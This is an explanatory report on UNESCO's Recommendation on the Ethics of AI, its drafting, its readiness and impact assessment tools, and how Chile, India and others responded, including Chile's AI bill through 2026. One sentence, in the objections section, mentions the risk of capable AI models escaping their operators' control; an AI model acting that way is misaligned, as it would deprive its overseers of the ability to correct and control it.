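# UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and its implementation

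## What the Recommendation says and how far it binds governments

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a voluntary international standard on how governments should regulate, buy and use artificial intelligence (AI). The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, adopted it on 23 November 2021, and UNESCO published it as a booklet the next year. The United States was not a member when it was adopted. The text has 141 numbered paragraphs. A fairly short part sets out values and principles, and a much longer part applies them to fields such as health, data and schooling. Most paragraphs in the longer part open with "Member States should".

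### The legal force of a recommendation

The General Conference, which adopted the Recommendation, is a meeting of all member states, held every two years, in which each state has one vote. Under UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), which dates from 1945, the Conference can send governments two kinds of text. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority and binds only the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs a simple majority, and states do not ratify it. The Conference uses it to set out principles and norms on a question and to invite governments to apply them through whatever laws or other steps their constitutional practice calls for.

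Member states still have two binding duties. Each must submit a recommendation to its "competent authorities", the national bodies with power over the subject, within a year of the close of the session that adopts it. The 2021 session closed on 24 November, so governments had until 24 November 2022. Each state must also report to UNESCO on the action it has taken, at times the Conference sets, and the Conference must consider those reports or summaries of them.

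Both duties are procedural. A government could meet them by sending the Recommendation to its parliament and reporting that it had changed nothing. UNESCO's constitution sets no penalty for failing to report, although a state that falls far enough behind on its dues normally loses its vote. The constitution also bars UNESCO from intervening in member states on matters "essentially within their domestic jurisdiction", which covers most of what a government does with AI in its own country.

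### From preliminary study to adoption

Under UNESCO's rules, the Conference needs a preliminary study before it can consider a new standard. Once it decides to create the standard, it must wait until at least its next session to adopt it. The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a UNESCO advisory body, produced a preliminary study on AI ethics in 2019. That November, the Conference instructed the Director-General, who heads UNESCO's permanent staff, to prepare a recommendation for the 2021 session.

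In March 2020 the Director-General set up an expert group, which worked online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. By early May it had written UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), which is dated 15 May and has six values and 12 principles. UNESCO scheduled a public consultation for June and July, and the group was to keep revising until the start of September. The result was UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It is undated, but the rules require a first draft to reach governments 14 months before the session, so it probably dates from about September 2020. It already had the four values and ten principles of the final text, with slightly different names.

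Governments then sent in comments, and in 2021 their representatives negotiated the wording in an intergovernmental meeting. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the meeting's second session on 25 June, is close to the text the Conference adopted in November.

Two additions from this last stage stand out. In both 2020 texts, the Conference recommends that member states "apply the provisions" of the Recommendation. The June 2021 text changed this to "apply on a voluntary basis the provisions", and the final text kept that wording. The June 2021 text also added a sentence against social scoring (rating people on their conduct or character and treating them better or worse accordingly) and mass surveillance. Neither UNESCO's May 2020 version nor its first draft opposed either practice by name. The final text kept the new sentence unchanged.

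The phrase that most weakens the Recommendation, "on a voluntary basis", and the sentence that most strengthens it were added within the same few months. The drafts don't identify who asked for either change, so they can't show whether the two were a bargain. The phrase has little legal effect. A recommendation never obliged anyone to carry out its contents, and the duty to report comes from UNESCO's constitution, which the phrase cannot alter. But it removes any doubt that implementation is voluntary, and a reluctant ministry can quote it.

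Other edits weakened the text in some places and strengthened it in others. UNESCO's first draft had a paragraph under which states should "develop and implement an international legal framework", and another under which UNESCO could publish an index comparing countries' AI ethics policies. The final text drops both. It also removes sexual orientation and gender identity from the lists of protected characteristics, which now cover them only through the phrase "any other grounds". The first draft called on public authorities only to check whether a proposed AI system would breach human rights law. Paragraph 57 of the final text adds that they should prohibit the use if it would.

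### Values, principles and the missing definition

The four values in UNESCO's final text are human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Paragraph 10 describes values as "motivating ideals" and principles as a more concrete version of them. The ten principles are:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
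- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- governance that is adaptive and involves many stakeholders

Most of these will be familiar to anyone who has read another set of AI principles. The 11 policy areas are less common and take up more than half of the text. They are ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, economy and labour, and health and social well-being. The first draft had ten, and communication and information became a separate area during the negotiations.

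The Recommendation describes AI systems as systems that can process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some element of reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. It does not define AI because, according to paragraph 2, any definition would have to change as the technology changed. The description covers both machine learning and older methods such as search, scheduling and optimisation. It also covers chatbots built since 2021 and, on a plain reading, software that draws up bus timetables.

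The Recommendation defines the people involved just as broadly. An "AI actor" is anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life cycle, which runs from research through trade and financing to disassembly, and the term includes end-users. Because it is so broad, the description has aged well, but it does not distinguish dangerous systems from trivial ones. Governments have to make that distinction in the assessments they carry out.

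### The paragraphs with most content

Paragraph 26 of UNESCO's final text contains the nearest thing to a test. Whoever decides to use AI, and then picks a method, should be able to justify the choice in three ways:

- (a) The method is appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim.
- (b) It does not infringe the Recommendation's values, and in particular does not violate human rights.
- (c) It suits the context and rests on "rigorous scientific foundations".

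A police force might want to buy software that is said to detect lies from facial movements. Catching offenders is a legitimate aim, but if research does not show that facial movements reveal lies, the purchase fails on (c), and there is no need to weigh privacy against public safety.

The test became stricter from draft to draft. In UNESCO's May 2020 version, condition (b) ruled out only an "excessive negative infringement" of values, and the experts later dropped the word "excessive". In UNESCO's first draft, the test still applied only to the choice between AI methods. The final version also applies it to the decision whether to use AI at all.

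The paragraph closes with the sentence from the 2021 negotiations: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The sentence has no exceptions, even for national security. It also does not define either practice, so a government can endorse it and maintain that its own camera network is targeted policing.

Two paragraphs of the Recommendation address life-and-death decisions. Under paragraph 26, a human should make the final determination when a decision may involve life and death or is hard to reverse. Paragraph 36 is less strict: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions but doesn't specify them. Autonomous weapons are the obvious case. UNESCO's first draft listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises. The final list has "security and policing" and "dual use" instead,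 and paragraph 1 now limits the whole Recommendation to matters within UNESCO's mandate. A defence ministry could therefore argue that paragraph 36 was never about weapons, though its wording would cover them.

Paragraph 38 is the one an ordinary person might most want to use. If someone's claim for a welfare benefit fails after a computer has scored it, for example, UNESCO's final text means that the agency should tell the claimant that an algorithm played a part, even if an official signed the letter. The claimant should also be able to learn the reasons and put a case to a designated member of staff with the power to review and correct the decision. The first draft had no such reviewer. Governments added one, but they also replaced a "right to be aware" of decisions based on AI with the weaker wording that people "should be fully informed".

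Under paragraph 68, which covers liability, states should not grant AI systems legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Ultimate responsibility must always lie with a human being or an existing kind of legal entity. Otherwise, a firm could avoid paying for damage by assigning blame to its software. This rule has been in every version since May 2020, and the negotiators barely changed it.

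Under paragraph 86, which covers environmental impact, states should ensure that AI actors favour methods that use less data, energy and resources, and should require evidence that an application will have its intended effect. Where that evidence is lacking, the precautionary principle applies (roughly, do not wait for proof of harm before guarding against it). Where the negative effects on the environment are disproportionate, "AI should not be used". The first draft did not include these last two provisions. The final one is a strong instruction to governments, but the paragraph does not define "disproportionate" or specify who decides, so it is hard to name a data centre that it would clearly rule out.

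The most exact rule covers health care. Under paragraph 123(e), regulators should ensure that AI assists but that final decisions on diagnosis and treatment "are taken always by humans". The word "always" was another late addition.

A trial of AI prescribing would be hard to reconcile with that word. Suppose a health regulator lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments from a short list without a doctor's visit. For the first group of patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out, which fits 123(e). Later, the physician reviews decisions only after the fact, and eventually checks only a sample. Those later stages do not fit, because the system has already made the decision by the time a human looks at the case.

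Under paragraph 123(e), humans should always make the decision on treatment, which is a decision about a particular patient. That leaves little room to argue that humans already made it when they chose the permitted drugs and designed the checks. Still, if the permitted drugs were a short list of creams, a patient with a mild skin condition and no doctor nearby might be better off under such a trial than under UNESCO's rule. Even if the trial breaks that rule, the Recommendation gives nobody the power to stop it.

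### When principles collide

These provisions can conflict, and paragraph 11 of UNESCO's final text sets out a general way to handle this. The expert group had written of "inevitable trade-offs" among values and principles, which governments changed to the more cautious "there may be tensions". Governments set out a procedure instead of ranking the principles: assess the particular case, apply proportionality, stay within human rights law, and consult the people with a stake in the outcome. Any limit on a human right needs a lawful basis and must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

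A city might use AI to flag children at risk of abuse. Under paragraph 39, serious threats to human rights may justify making the code or the data available for scrutiny. But the data are case files on families, so publishing them would violate privacy. Following paragraph 11, the city would ask whether a smaller step would achieve the same end, and might let an independent auditor inspect the files under a duty of confidence. This is sensible, but a competent data protection lawyer would probably have reached the same result without the Recommendation.

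The procedure works less well when governments disagree about how much weight a principle deserves, because two governments can follow each step in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. Human rights still set a minimum standard, since paragraph 65 allows for local customs and religious traditions but affirms "the precedence and universality of human rights".

### Objections and replies

The most pointed objection is that China, which has one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras, was among the states that adopted the sentence against mass surveillance in paragraph 26. If such a government can agree to that sentence without shutting down any of its surveillance, the sentence may seem to be worth very little.

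Defenders can answer that the same is true of human rights treaties, which abusive governments have ratified for decades and critics have quoted back at them. The sentence is worth having, because a citizen or a foreign ministry can now cite it. But the treaties come with definitions, case law and committees that examine complaints. The Recommendation has none of these, so the comparison gives fairly modest grounds for hope.

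Another criticism is that the Recommendation contains little about the dangers of the most capable AI models, such as helping people build weapons or escaping their operators' control. Its principle of safety and security is two sentences long. Paragraph 64 covers research into safety risks and international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", and the text briefly mentions malicious uses. Under paragraph 51, developers should also test systems that pose potential risks to human rights before releasing them.

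UNESCO's May 2020 version called for continuous research into the risks of "long-term AI" in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". The experts removed this wording by the first draft, before governments began to negotiate. The usual defence of the omission, that governments finished their work a year before the release of ChatGPT, is therefore only half convincing. A better defence is that UNESCO works on education, science and culture, and that other bodies are better placed to examine frontier models.

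Supporters have a stronger case when they point to subjects that other sets of principles tend to omit. On gender, UNESCO's final text recommends that states set aside money in public budgets for gender-related schemes, include a gender action plan in national digital policy, and steer research and innovation funds towards companies where women are represented. Its environmental provisions also cover the mining of raw materials for hardware.

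Under the Recommendation, richer states should help fund poorer countries' participation in international talks on AI and make it easier for their delegates to travel. Developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should also keep to those standards when exporting to countries that have none (paragraph 120). Developers may be tempted to sell abroad what they could not sell at home, so this provision would be valuable if exporting states wrote it into law.

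The plainest objection to the Recommendation is that it is voluntary and often vague. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where necessary" appear throughout, and several paragraphs only invite states to "consider" something. A sound but limited defence of its voluntary status is that a treaty would have bound only the states that ratified it, whereas the Recommendation reached every member state within two years of the mandate.

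The reply to the charge of vagueness is that no single threshold could suit 193 countries with very different laws, budgets and technical staff. This holds for some paragraphs better than others. A ministry could copy the substance of paragraph 38 directly into a statute, but someone would have to decide what counts as disproportionate before it could do the same with paragraph 86. Provisions like paragraph 86 depend heavily on the two instruments that UNESCO undertook to develop in paragraph 49, one for assessing a country's readiness and one for assessing a single AI system.

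## How the readiness and impact assessments work

UNESCO launched both assessments in Prague on 13 December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the ethics of AI, and published them as booklets the following year. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) covers a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. The Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) covers one AI system, usually one that a public body wants to buy. Paragraphs 49 and 131 of the Recommendation provide for them, but no government has to use either.

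### Who does what in a readiness assessment

The annex to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out the division of work. A government can request an assessment, or UNESCO can propose one after consulting its field offices. The work then runs roughly like this:

1. UNESCO secures support from senior politicians, so that ministries will cooperate, and sets up a national stakeholder team.
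2. If there is money, UNESCO hires a local consultant or organisation to coordinate the team and pull its answers together.
3. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and they agree on a timetable.
4. The team fills in the questionnaire. At a mid-term workshop it looks for gaps, and it may go back to the senior officials for data that was hard to get.
5. The team presents a draft country report to a wider group for comment, and UNESCO introduces the EIA.
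6. UNESCO publishes the country report, with a roadmap of the institutions that the country should build or strengthen.

This is only an example, and each country can adapt it. A government can also ask for a second assessment to measure its progress.

The team should ideally include UNESCO staff, officials from several ministries, academics, and people from civil society and business. UNESCO is not quite consistent about who is in charge. The main text says that an independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with the team's support, while the annex says that the team leads and the consultant coordinates. This matters because the team includes officials from the ministries under review. UNESCO does not specify who decides whether a finding stays in the report if, for example, a researcher concludes that a ministry ignores its own data protection law.

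Different kinds of organisations carry out the assessments, and they might well notice different things in the same country. In Paraguay, the digital rights group TEDIC did the work with technical support from UNESCO's AI ethics unit. In India, a law firm, Ikigai Law, did it, according to The Mainstream's *India Undergoes AI Readiness Review Using UNESCO's Global Framework*. A consulting firm, PMCG, is running Ukraine's assessment. PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* describes a steering committee of ministries, regulators, researchers, companies and others, which will validate the main stages of the work.

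### What the questionnaire covers

After five general questions, the RAM has five dimensions. The questions in this table are paraphrased.

| Dimension | Main subjects | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | AI strategy and regulation, data protection, procurement, redress | Can people use freedom of information law to find out how public bodies use AI? |
| Social and cultural | Equality, public trust, environment, health, culture | Is there data for training AI in the country's indigenous languages? |
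| Scientific and educational | Research, AI talent, teaching | How many degree programmes per capita offer a module on AI ethics or a similar subject? |
| Economic | Jobs, company spending, investment | Is there a strategy for AI's effects on the labour market? |
| Technical | Connectivity, standards, computing, official statistics | How far away is the nearest data centre? |

The national AI strategy gets the closest attention, with ten follow-up questions. The team has to find out whether the strategy has a detailed implementation plan, whether it includes "budgetary allocations for the measures it recommends", and whether anyone has assessed how well it works. The budget question is probably the most useful, because governments publish AI strategies fairly easily and a strategy without funding is unlikely to change much.

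Many other questions require a number, which the team or UNESCO can often take from an existing data set. The figures range from the share of people with electricity to the number of "Kaggle grandmasters" per capita (grandmaster is the top rank on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions).

No question in the RAM mentions social scoring or mass surveillance, even though the Recommendation opposes both. A government could complete the questionnaire without describing its camera networks. The RAM also has no questions specifically about generative AI, and its computing questions cover the number of data centres but not their size or the chips inside them.

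### Why UNESCO does not rank countries

UNESCO says it avoids ranking countries because it wants them to exchange good practice and collect better data, though it leaves room for comparisons on specific topics. Governments had already dropped the proposed index of AI ethics policies from the Recommendation, so a ranking through the RAM would have been provocative.

A ranking would also be hard to produce from this material. The RAM has no scores or weights, and where an international data set omits a country, the team may use local figures "even if not fully comparable". If countries were ranked, a government that expected to come near the bottom would probably never ask for an assessment.

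Still, one drawback of a roadmap is that it is harder to turn into a headline than a ranking. A newspaper can report that a country came 94th, and a minister may then want to improve its rank.

### The limits of the method

The RAM depends on governments at every stage. Governments can decline an assessment, and a ministry that does not want to share data can delay providing it. UNESCO accepts that teams may not be able to answer every question, as long as they provide enough information to cover each category. This is reasonable for poor countries with weak statistics, but it also lets a team leave out an awkward answer and still finish the assessment.

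Money limits the work too. UNESCO adapts each assessment to the available budget, and one consultant may cover several countries.

The borrowed data sets vary in quality. For cybersecurity, UNESCO refers teams to a ranking by Comparitech, a website that reviews consumer security products. One economic question, about spending on AI services in industry code 62, is muddled. A footnote defines code 62 as stockbrokers and commodity dealers, but a few lines later code 62.0 means computer programming, so a team that followed the footnote would measure the wrong industry.

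A more serious problem is that having a law doesn't mean the law works. UNESCO knows this, and asks more than 20 times in the questionnaire whether anyone has assessed the efficacy of a law or policy. But a "yes" means only that an evaluation exists, which may be damning, and a "no" leaves open whether the law or policy works.

The RAM covers whether a data protection regulator exists and what its mandate is, but not how many complaints it has received, how many fines it has imposed or how many staff it has. A researcher would need those figures to judge whether the law works. On freedom of information, UNESCO links to a website that rates the strength of countries' laws, but tells teams they need to report only whether a law exists. UNESCO encourages teams to add more, so a good researcher can fill these gaps, though a hurried one may only list the country's laws.

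### Who pays, and whether the method has changed

Outside donors pay for much of the work. In a submission to a United Nations commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) listed three:

- The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy, has funded assessments in four countries, then five more, then a further six.
- Japan has funded six, then 12, then another six, with a focus on Africa and small island states.
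- The European Commission is funding a project in 18 countries, which is meant to pilot both the RAM and the EIA.

If no country appears twice, that makes 57 of the more than 70 countries in which UNESCO was using the RAM by November 2025. The donors do not pay only for poor countries. The foundation also supported India's report, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The programme would shrink quickly if two or three donors stopped funding it, and repeat assessments would probably be among the first cuts.

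The foundation's third grant also covers a synthesis of the completed assessments and what UNESCO calls "refining the methodology". UNESCO does not appear to have published a revision of the 2023 edition yet.

### How the impact assessment works

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is written mainly for officials who buy AI systems, though companies can use it too. Officials should start the assessment before buying a system, use it to choose a supplier and write the contract, and return to it periodically once the system is running.

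The first part consists of scoping questions. The buyer describes the system and its purpose, names the person with final authority over it, and plans how to consult the people it will affect. This part also contains the proportionality screening, which applies the test in paragraph 26. The buyer must explain why an AI system is better than a non-algorithmic option, say whether a simpler method would do, and check for social scoring, mass surveillance and effects that are hard to reverse.

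The screening is weaker than paragraph 26 of the Recommendation in one respect. The paragraph requires "rigorous scientific foundations", but UNESCO leaves out "scientific" when quoting it. The four questions on proportionality require evidence that the method works only if the system is already in use. Questions about testing come later, under safety, but a buyer would ideally see that evidence before going any further.

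The second part goes through the Recommendation's principles in seven groups. For each group, the buyer first lists the safeguards in place, such as tests for bias or a way to appeal. The buyer then fills in one table of possible benefits and another of possible harms. Each harm gets a rating for:

- scale, from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic"
- scope, meaning who is affected and for how long
- remediability, or how easily the victims could be restored to their earlier position
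- likelihood, from "low" to "very high"

Finally, the buyer sets out what else it will do to reduce the harm, and which extreme cases would justify stopping the system immediately.

### An illustration: software that flags welfare fraud

Suppose a city wants software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. Because the city holds the claims data, under UNESCO's guidance it can answer more of the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) than a buyer without data could. It would complete most of the scoping questions and privacy section, and some of the questions about biased data.

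The city would first have to say why it needs AI. It could instead check claims against payroll records or audit a random sample. If either method would catch about as much fraud as AI, the city should drop the purchase before any company spends money on a bid.

The city must next consider social scoring. Software that checks whether a claim matches the rules on income is fairly safe in this respect. The city should drop or narrow any plan to combine claimants' debts, past addresses and social media posts into a general rating of trustworthiness. It must also consider whether someone else, such as another department that asks to borrow the system, could adapt it for social scoring.

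The city would then send bidders the questions it can't answer itself. Bidders would have to disclose which other models their software depends on, how they tested it, whether its accuracy differs between groups, and whether public authorities can get a copy of the code. The city could score these answers as part of the tender and write the promises into the contract.

Suppose one bidder's software catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the city has 10,000 claims and 2% are fraudulent, the software will correctly flag 160 claims and wrongly flag 490. About three flags in four will be mistakes. The EIA has no question about this proportion, so the city would have to work it out itself.

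The harm from a wrong flag therefore depends heavily on what happens next. It is minor and easy to repair if an official reads the file and drops the matter, but if payments stop automatically, a family could miss its rent. UNESCO gives economic loss as an example of "low" remediability, and with 490 mistakes the likelihood is "very high". The city should not sign a contract for a system that cuts off payments without a human decision, or one whose flags officials can't explain or overrule. It could also decide in advance to switch the system off if, say, disabled claimants were wrongly flagged at several times the usual rate.

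The EIA does not require the city to do any of this. It has no pass mark and no formula for combining the ratings, and UNESCO admits that the ratings depend partly on the "arbitrary judgement" of the people filling in the form. An official under pressure to cut spending could rate every harm as moderate. UNESCO encourages public bodies to publish the completed form, which would let journalists and auditors check it, but a city can keep it private.

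### Pilots of the impact assessment

The few pilots of the EIA have been in Latin America. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, an undated case study written with help from AI, describes a project that UNESCO and GobLab UAI, a university laboratory in Chile, began in 2024. Bogotá's city government assessed Chatico, its chatbot for residents. Five public bodies in Peru assessed systems in fields such as agriculture and energy regulation. In Paraguay, the private firm Excelsis tried the EIA on a chatbot it uses for company data.

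Participants told the organisers that the exercise had started new conversations, and several called it transformative. In Bogotá, it raised questions about how the city managed residents' data and whether it supervised its chatbot well enough. Apolitical found no published account of what any of the institutions then changed. Bogotá and Excelsis were assessing chatbots they already had, so their pilots did not test the EIA for its main purpose, deciding what to buy.

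Teams typically answered more than 100 questions and completed 14 tables of benefits and harms in one or two sessions of about half a day each, which suggests that some of the answers were brief. Others have adapted the EIA to narrower uses. For example, *From principles to practice* (2025) turns it into a matrix for evaluating AI learning platforms.

The pilot teams wanted plainer language, an interactive online version, and a modular structure so that each institution could focus on the parts most relevant to it. UNESCO is using their suggestions to revise the tool, according to Apolitical. The modular structure is riskier than the plainer language, because a city buying fraud software might decide that fairness is less relevant and neglect it.

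## What the country reports found and what governments did next

UNESCO was working on readiness assessments with "more than fifty countries" when it launched its first country report, on Chile, according to its launch notice. By November 2025 it put the number at over 70. Both figures cover every country where UNESCO was using the method, with or without a published report, and UNESCO gave no separate total for those with one.

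That total must be lower, because an assessment takes a year or more. Lao PDR's began in January 2025 and led to a report in January 2026, India's took 18 months, and Ukraine's is still under way. The figure of 70 therefore strongly suggests that governments are interested, but it is weak evidence that they have changed anything.

### Common findings

In its November 2025 submission to the UN commission, UNESCO picked out weaknesses from several assessments. The table adds two figures from Chile.

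| Country | Finding |
|---|---|
| South Africa | 15% of people have basic computing skills and 5% have advanced ones, against global averages of about 44% and 7.5% |
| Kenya | 17% of people in rural areas are connected to the internet, against 44% in urban areas; most of the nine data centres are in Nairobi |
| Indonesia | Research and development gets 0.2% of GDP; the country needs 9 million more technology workers by 2030 |
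| Senegal | Women make up fewer than 30% of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics |
| Chile | Public spending on research and development was 0.34% of GDP in 2020; access to fast fixed-line internet was 70% in urban areas and 10% in rural ones in 2022 |

Most of these findings are development statistics, often from existing data sets, rather than findings about the ethics of AI. Some were already familiar to governments. Kenyan ministers, for example, knew that villages have worse internet access than Nairobi. The findings still matter because a country can't supervise AI systems without people who understand them.

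Another finding from Senegal is closer to the Recommendation's concerns. Farming tools and environmental models built on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in the countryside and in local languages. UNESCO does not name the tools.

In 2025, UNESCO wrote that poor coordination on data between Chile's ministries "had resulted in" three other problems: no policy on AI and the environment, gaps in officials' knowledge, and too little information on how technology affects vulnerable groups.

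UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) does not support that chain of causes. In it, experts listed nine obstacles to AI policy, with data sharing, officials' knowledge and the missing analysis of vulnerable groups as separate items. The lack of an environmental policy comes up elsewhere in the report. The report has no figure for how badly ministries share data, but it does describe a 2019 law that requires public bodies to connect their systems, and a new platform for doing so. Ministries may well share data poorly, but UNESCO did not link this to the other problems until two years later.

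### What UNESCO told Chile

Chile is the best case for judging the effect a report can have, because it was the first country to finish one and its government has had three years to respond.

The Chilean report is strongest on data protection, where it goes well beyond checking whether a law exists. The country's law dated from 1999, and Congress had approved only four of 60 proposed amendments. The team listed eight defects, including weak penalties, too many exceptions for sensitive data, and loose limits on what public bodies could do with personal information. No single authority enforced the law. The team also found that nobody had to tell citizens or consumers when an AI system was in use, which falls far short of paragraph 38 of the Recommendation.

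UNESCO then made 20 recommendations, each with a deadline and a responsible institution. They ranged from passing two bills to studying why Chileans file so few AI patents. The list is specific enough for a civil servant to use, unlike much of the Recommendation itself.

Some of the advice fits the Recommendation poorly. Paragraph 26 opposes mass surveillance and makes no exceptions, but UNESCO advised Chile to prohibit unacceptable uses "such as mass surveillance without proper consent". A whole population could hardly give consent, and a government could use the phrase as a loophole. UNESCO also advised Chile to simplify permits for data centres to attract investment, while recommending a working group to study AI's environmental impact. Under a more cautious reading of paragraph 86, UNESCO would have advised Chile to study the impact before simplifying the permits.

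UNESCO gave low priority to ways to check whether Chile carried out its AI policy, such as a compliance report in 2025. That was probably a mistake, since the report would have answered many of the questions below.

### Did the report change Chilean policy?

The main recommendations look like this when set beside what was already happening:

| Recommendation | Position in 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
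| Pass the data protection bill | In its final stages in Congress | Became law in 2024 |
| Pass the cybersecurity bill | In the second chamber | Became law in 2024 |
| Update the national AI policy | Ministry already revising it | New policy launched in May 2024 |
| Prepare an AI law and a body to supervise AI | Members of Congress had filed a bill in April | No law yet; government filed a replacement text in December 2026 |

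The two laws are the firmest results, and they created a data protection agency and a national cybersecurity agency. But the bills already included both agencies when UNESCO recommended passing them with "maximum urgency". The advice might have sped the bills up slightly, though Chile would almost certainly have passed them anyway.

UNESCO has a better claim to have influenced Chile's AI policy. UNESCO (2024) announced that Chile had launched the policy and introduced an AI bill "following" UNESCO's recommendations. Digital Watch's *Chile introduces updated national AI policy and new AI legislation* repeated this, saying that both "stem from" the report. Marca Chile (2024) reported that UNESCO's Director-General praised Chile at the launch for turning the assessment into concrete actions.

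The assessment could not have caused the government to revise its 2021 policy, but it probably affected what the government wrote. The science ministry was already revising the policy during the assessment and planned to publish the new one by the end of 2023. A committee of ministers for incorporating the Recommendation first met in August 2023. Foresight Consulting (2024), the firm that carried out the assessment, described its task as gathering information for UNESCO and producing insights for the policy update. The assessment was part of the revision from early on.

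Its effect on the content is harder to judge. The 2021 policy had three parts: enabling factors; development and adoption; and ethics, regulation and socioeconomic impacts. According to *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a slide presentation on the policy and the bill, the new policy keeps the first two headings and calls the third "governance and ethics". The action plan went from 185 initiatives to 177, across 14 ministries, though the new initiatives could still differ a great deal from the old ones.

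There is less evidence of new funding. The 2021 plan came with 26 billion pesos of public investment, about US$32 million. UNESCO advised the government to secure the new plan through decrees or the national budget, but the presentation gives the number of initiatives and ministries involved without giving an amount in pesos.

### Chile's AI bill

UNESCO's claim is weakest on the AI bill. Members of Congress filed the first version in April 2023, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026), an entry in a policy database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. UNESCO did not hold its consultations in Chile until that June and July. The first version of the bill took the European Union's AI rules as its model.

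President Gabriel Boric's government introduced its own bill on 7 May 2024, five days after launching the policy. In the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), Boric described AI as machine-based systems that infer outputs, such as predictions or decisions, from the inputs they receive. This description closely follows the OECD's definition, which the EU also adapted. UNESCO's description, which refers to "intelligent behaviour", is quite different.

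Congress merged the two bills. The combined bill sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and gives developers and users more duties as the risk rises (CNN Chile, *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*, 2026). It bans social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places. A supervisory body could audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM, a Chilean unit of account (more than US$1 million).

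The risk levels in Chile's AI bill came from the EU, since the Recommendation has none. The bill's ban on social scoring matches both EU law and paragraph 26 of the Recommendation, and its supervisory body matches UNESCO's advice to Chile. According to *Proyecto Ley IA*, the drafters drew on European rules, UNESCO and OECD principles, and work in both chambers of Congress. Given the other sources, the bill would probably have looked similar without UNESCO.

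The Chamber of Deputies approved the merged bill and sent it to the Senate, as CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports. In *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (December 2025), Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara examined the "tensions and limitations" of the bill's design.

José Antonio Kast then became president of Chile in March 2026, and by August his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, was preparing to replace the whole text of Boric's bill. She called it "incongruous" and too close to European law, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), and looked to the United States and Singapore instead. In October, Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported that her version would have no risk categories. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, experts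 interviewed by Corvalán (2026) warned that the hard part would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

In November, a Senate committee stopped waiting for the new text and unanimously backed the existing bill in principle. The government filed its replacement on 4 December. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes it as a framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation. The new text concentrates on the state's own use of AI and leaves penalties to other laws. Congress can still amend or reject it.

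UNESCO had partly anticipated this in its 2023 report, which listed Chile's four-year presidential cycle as one of nine obstacles because it makes long-term policy difficult. In the same report, UNESCO praised the "remarkable continuity" of Chile's strategy across two governments and took it as a good sign for the future, but the arrival of a third government put the AI bill in doubt.

Lincolao could also quote the report in her own defence, because UNESCO warned that overregulation can raise the cost of innovation and gave high priority to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under looser rules and close supervision. Boric's ministers could quote the passages on oversight, accountability and prohibited uses. Both sides can easily accept the advice because it suits them both, but it gives UNESCO little influence over which side wins.

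### India and countries without a strategy

India's assessment was larger than Chile's and led to less specific advice. UNESCO (2026) and India's electronics ministry launched the report on 16 February 2026, after consulting more than 600 people through five regional meetings, interviews and focus groups. Chile's assessment involved more than 300 people in a country with roughly a seventieth of India's population, so India consulted a much smaller share of its people.

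The Indian report puts the country's share of the world's AI talent at 16% and counts more than 86,000 AI patents filed since 2010. Chile's report treats that country's low number of AI patents as a problem. India's main gaps are in law and in planning for workers, particularly the many in informal jobs.

UNESCO made eight recommendations for India and named the institutions responsible for them. The first is a review of risks and laws across sectors. Others include guidelines for developers, better coordination between the central government and the states, and wider use of AIKosh, a platform for sharing data sets. Compliance will be harder to judge than in Chile, where UNESCO urged Congress to pass two bills, because the recommendations for India mostly call for further study, guidance and coordination. The India report is also less than a year old, so it is too soon to expect much legislation.

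A report might have more influence in a country that has no AI strategy yet, because advice is easier to follow before plans are settled. Announcing the launch in Lao PDR, UNESCO (2026) said that the findings would inform a national strategy that the government was still drafting. It expected about 250 people at the launch workshop.

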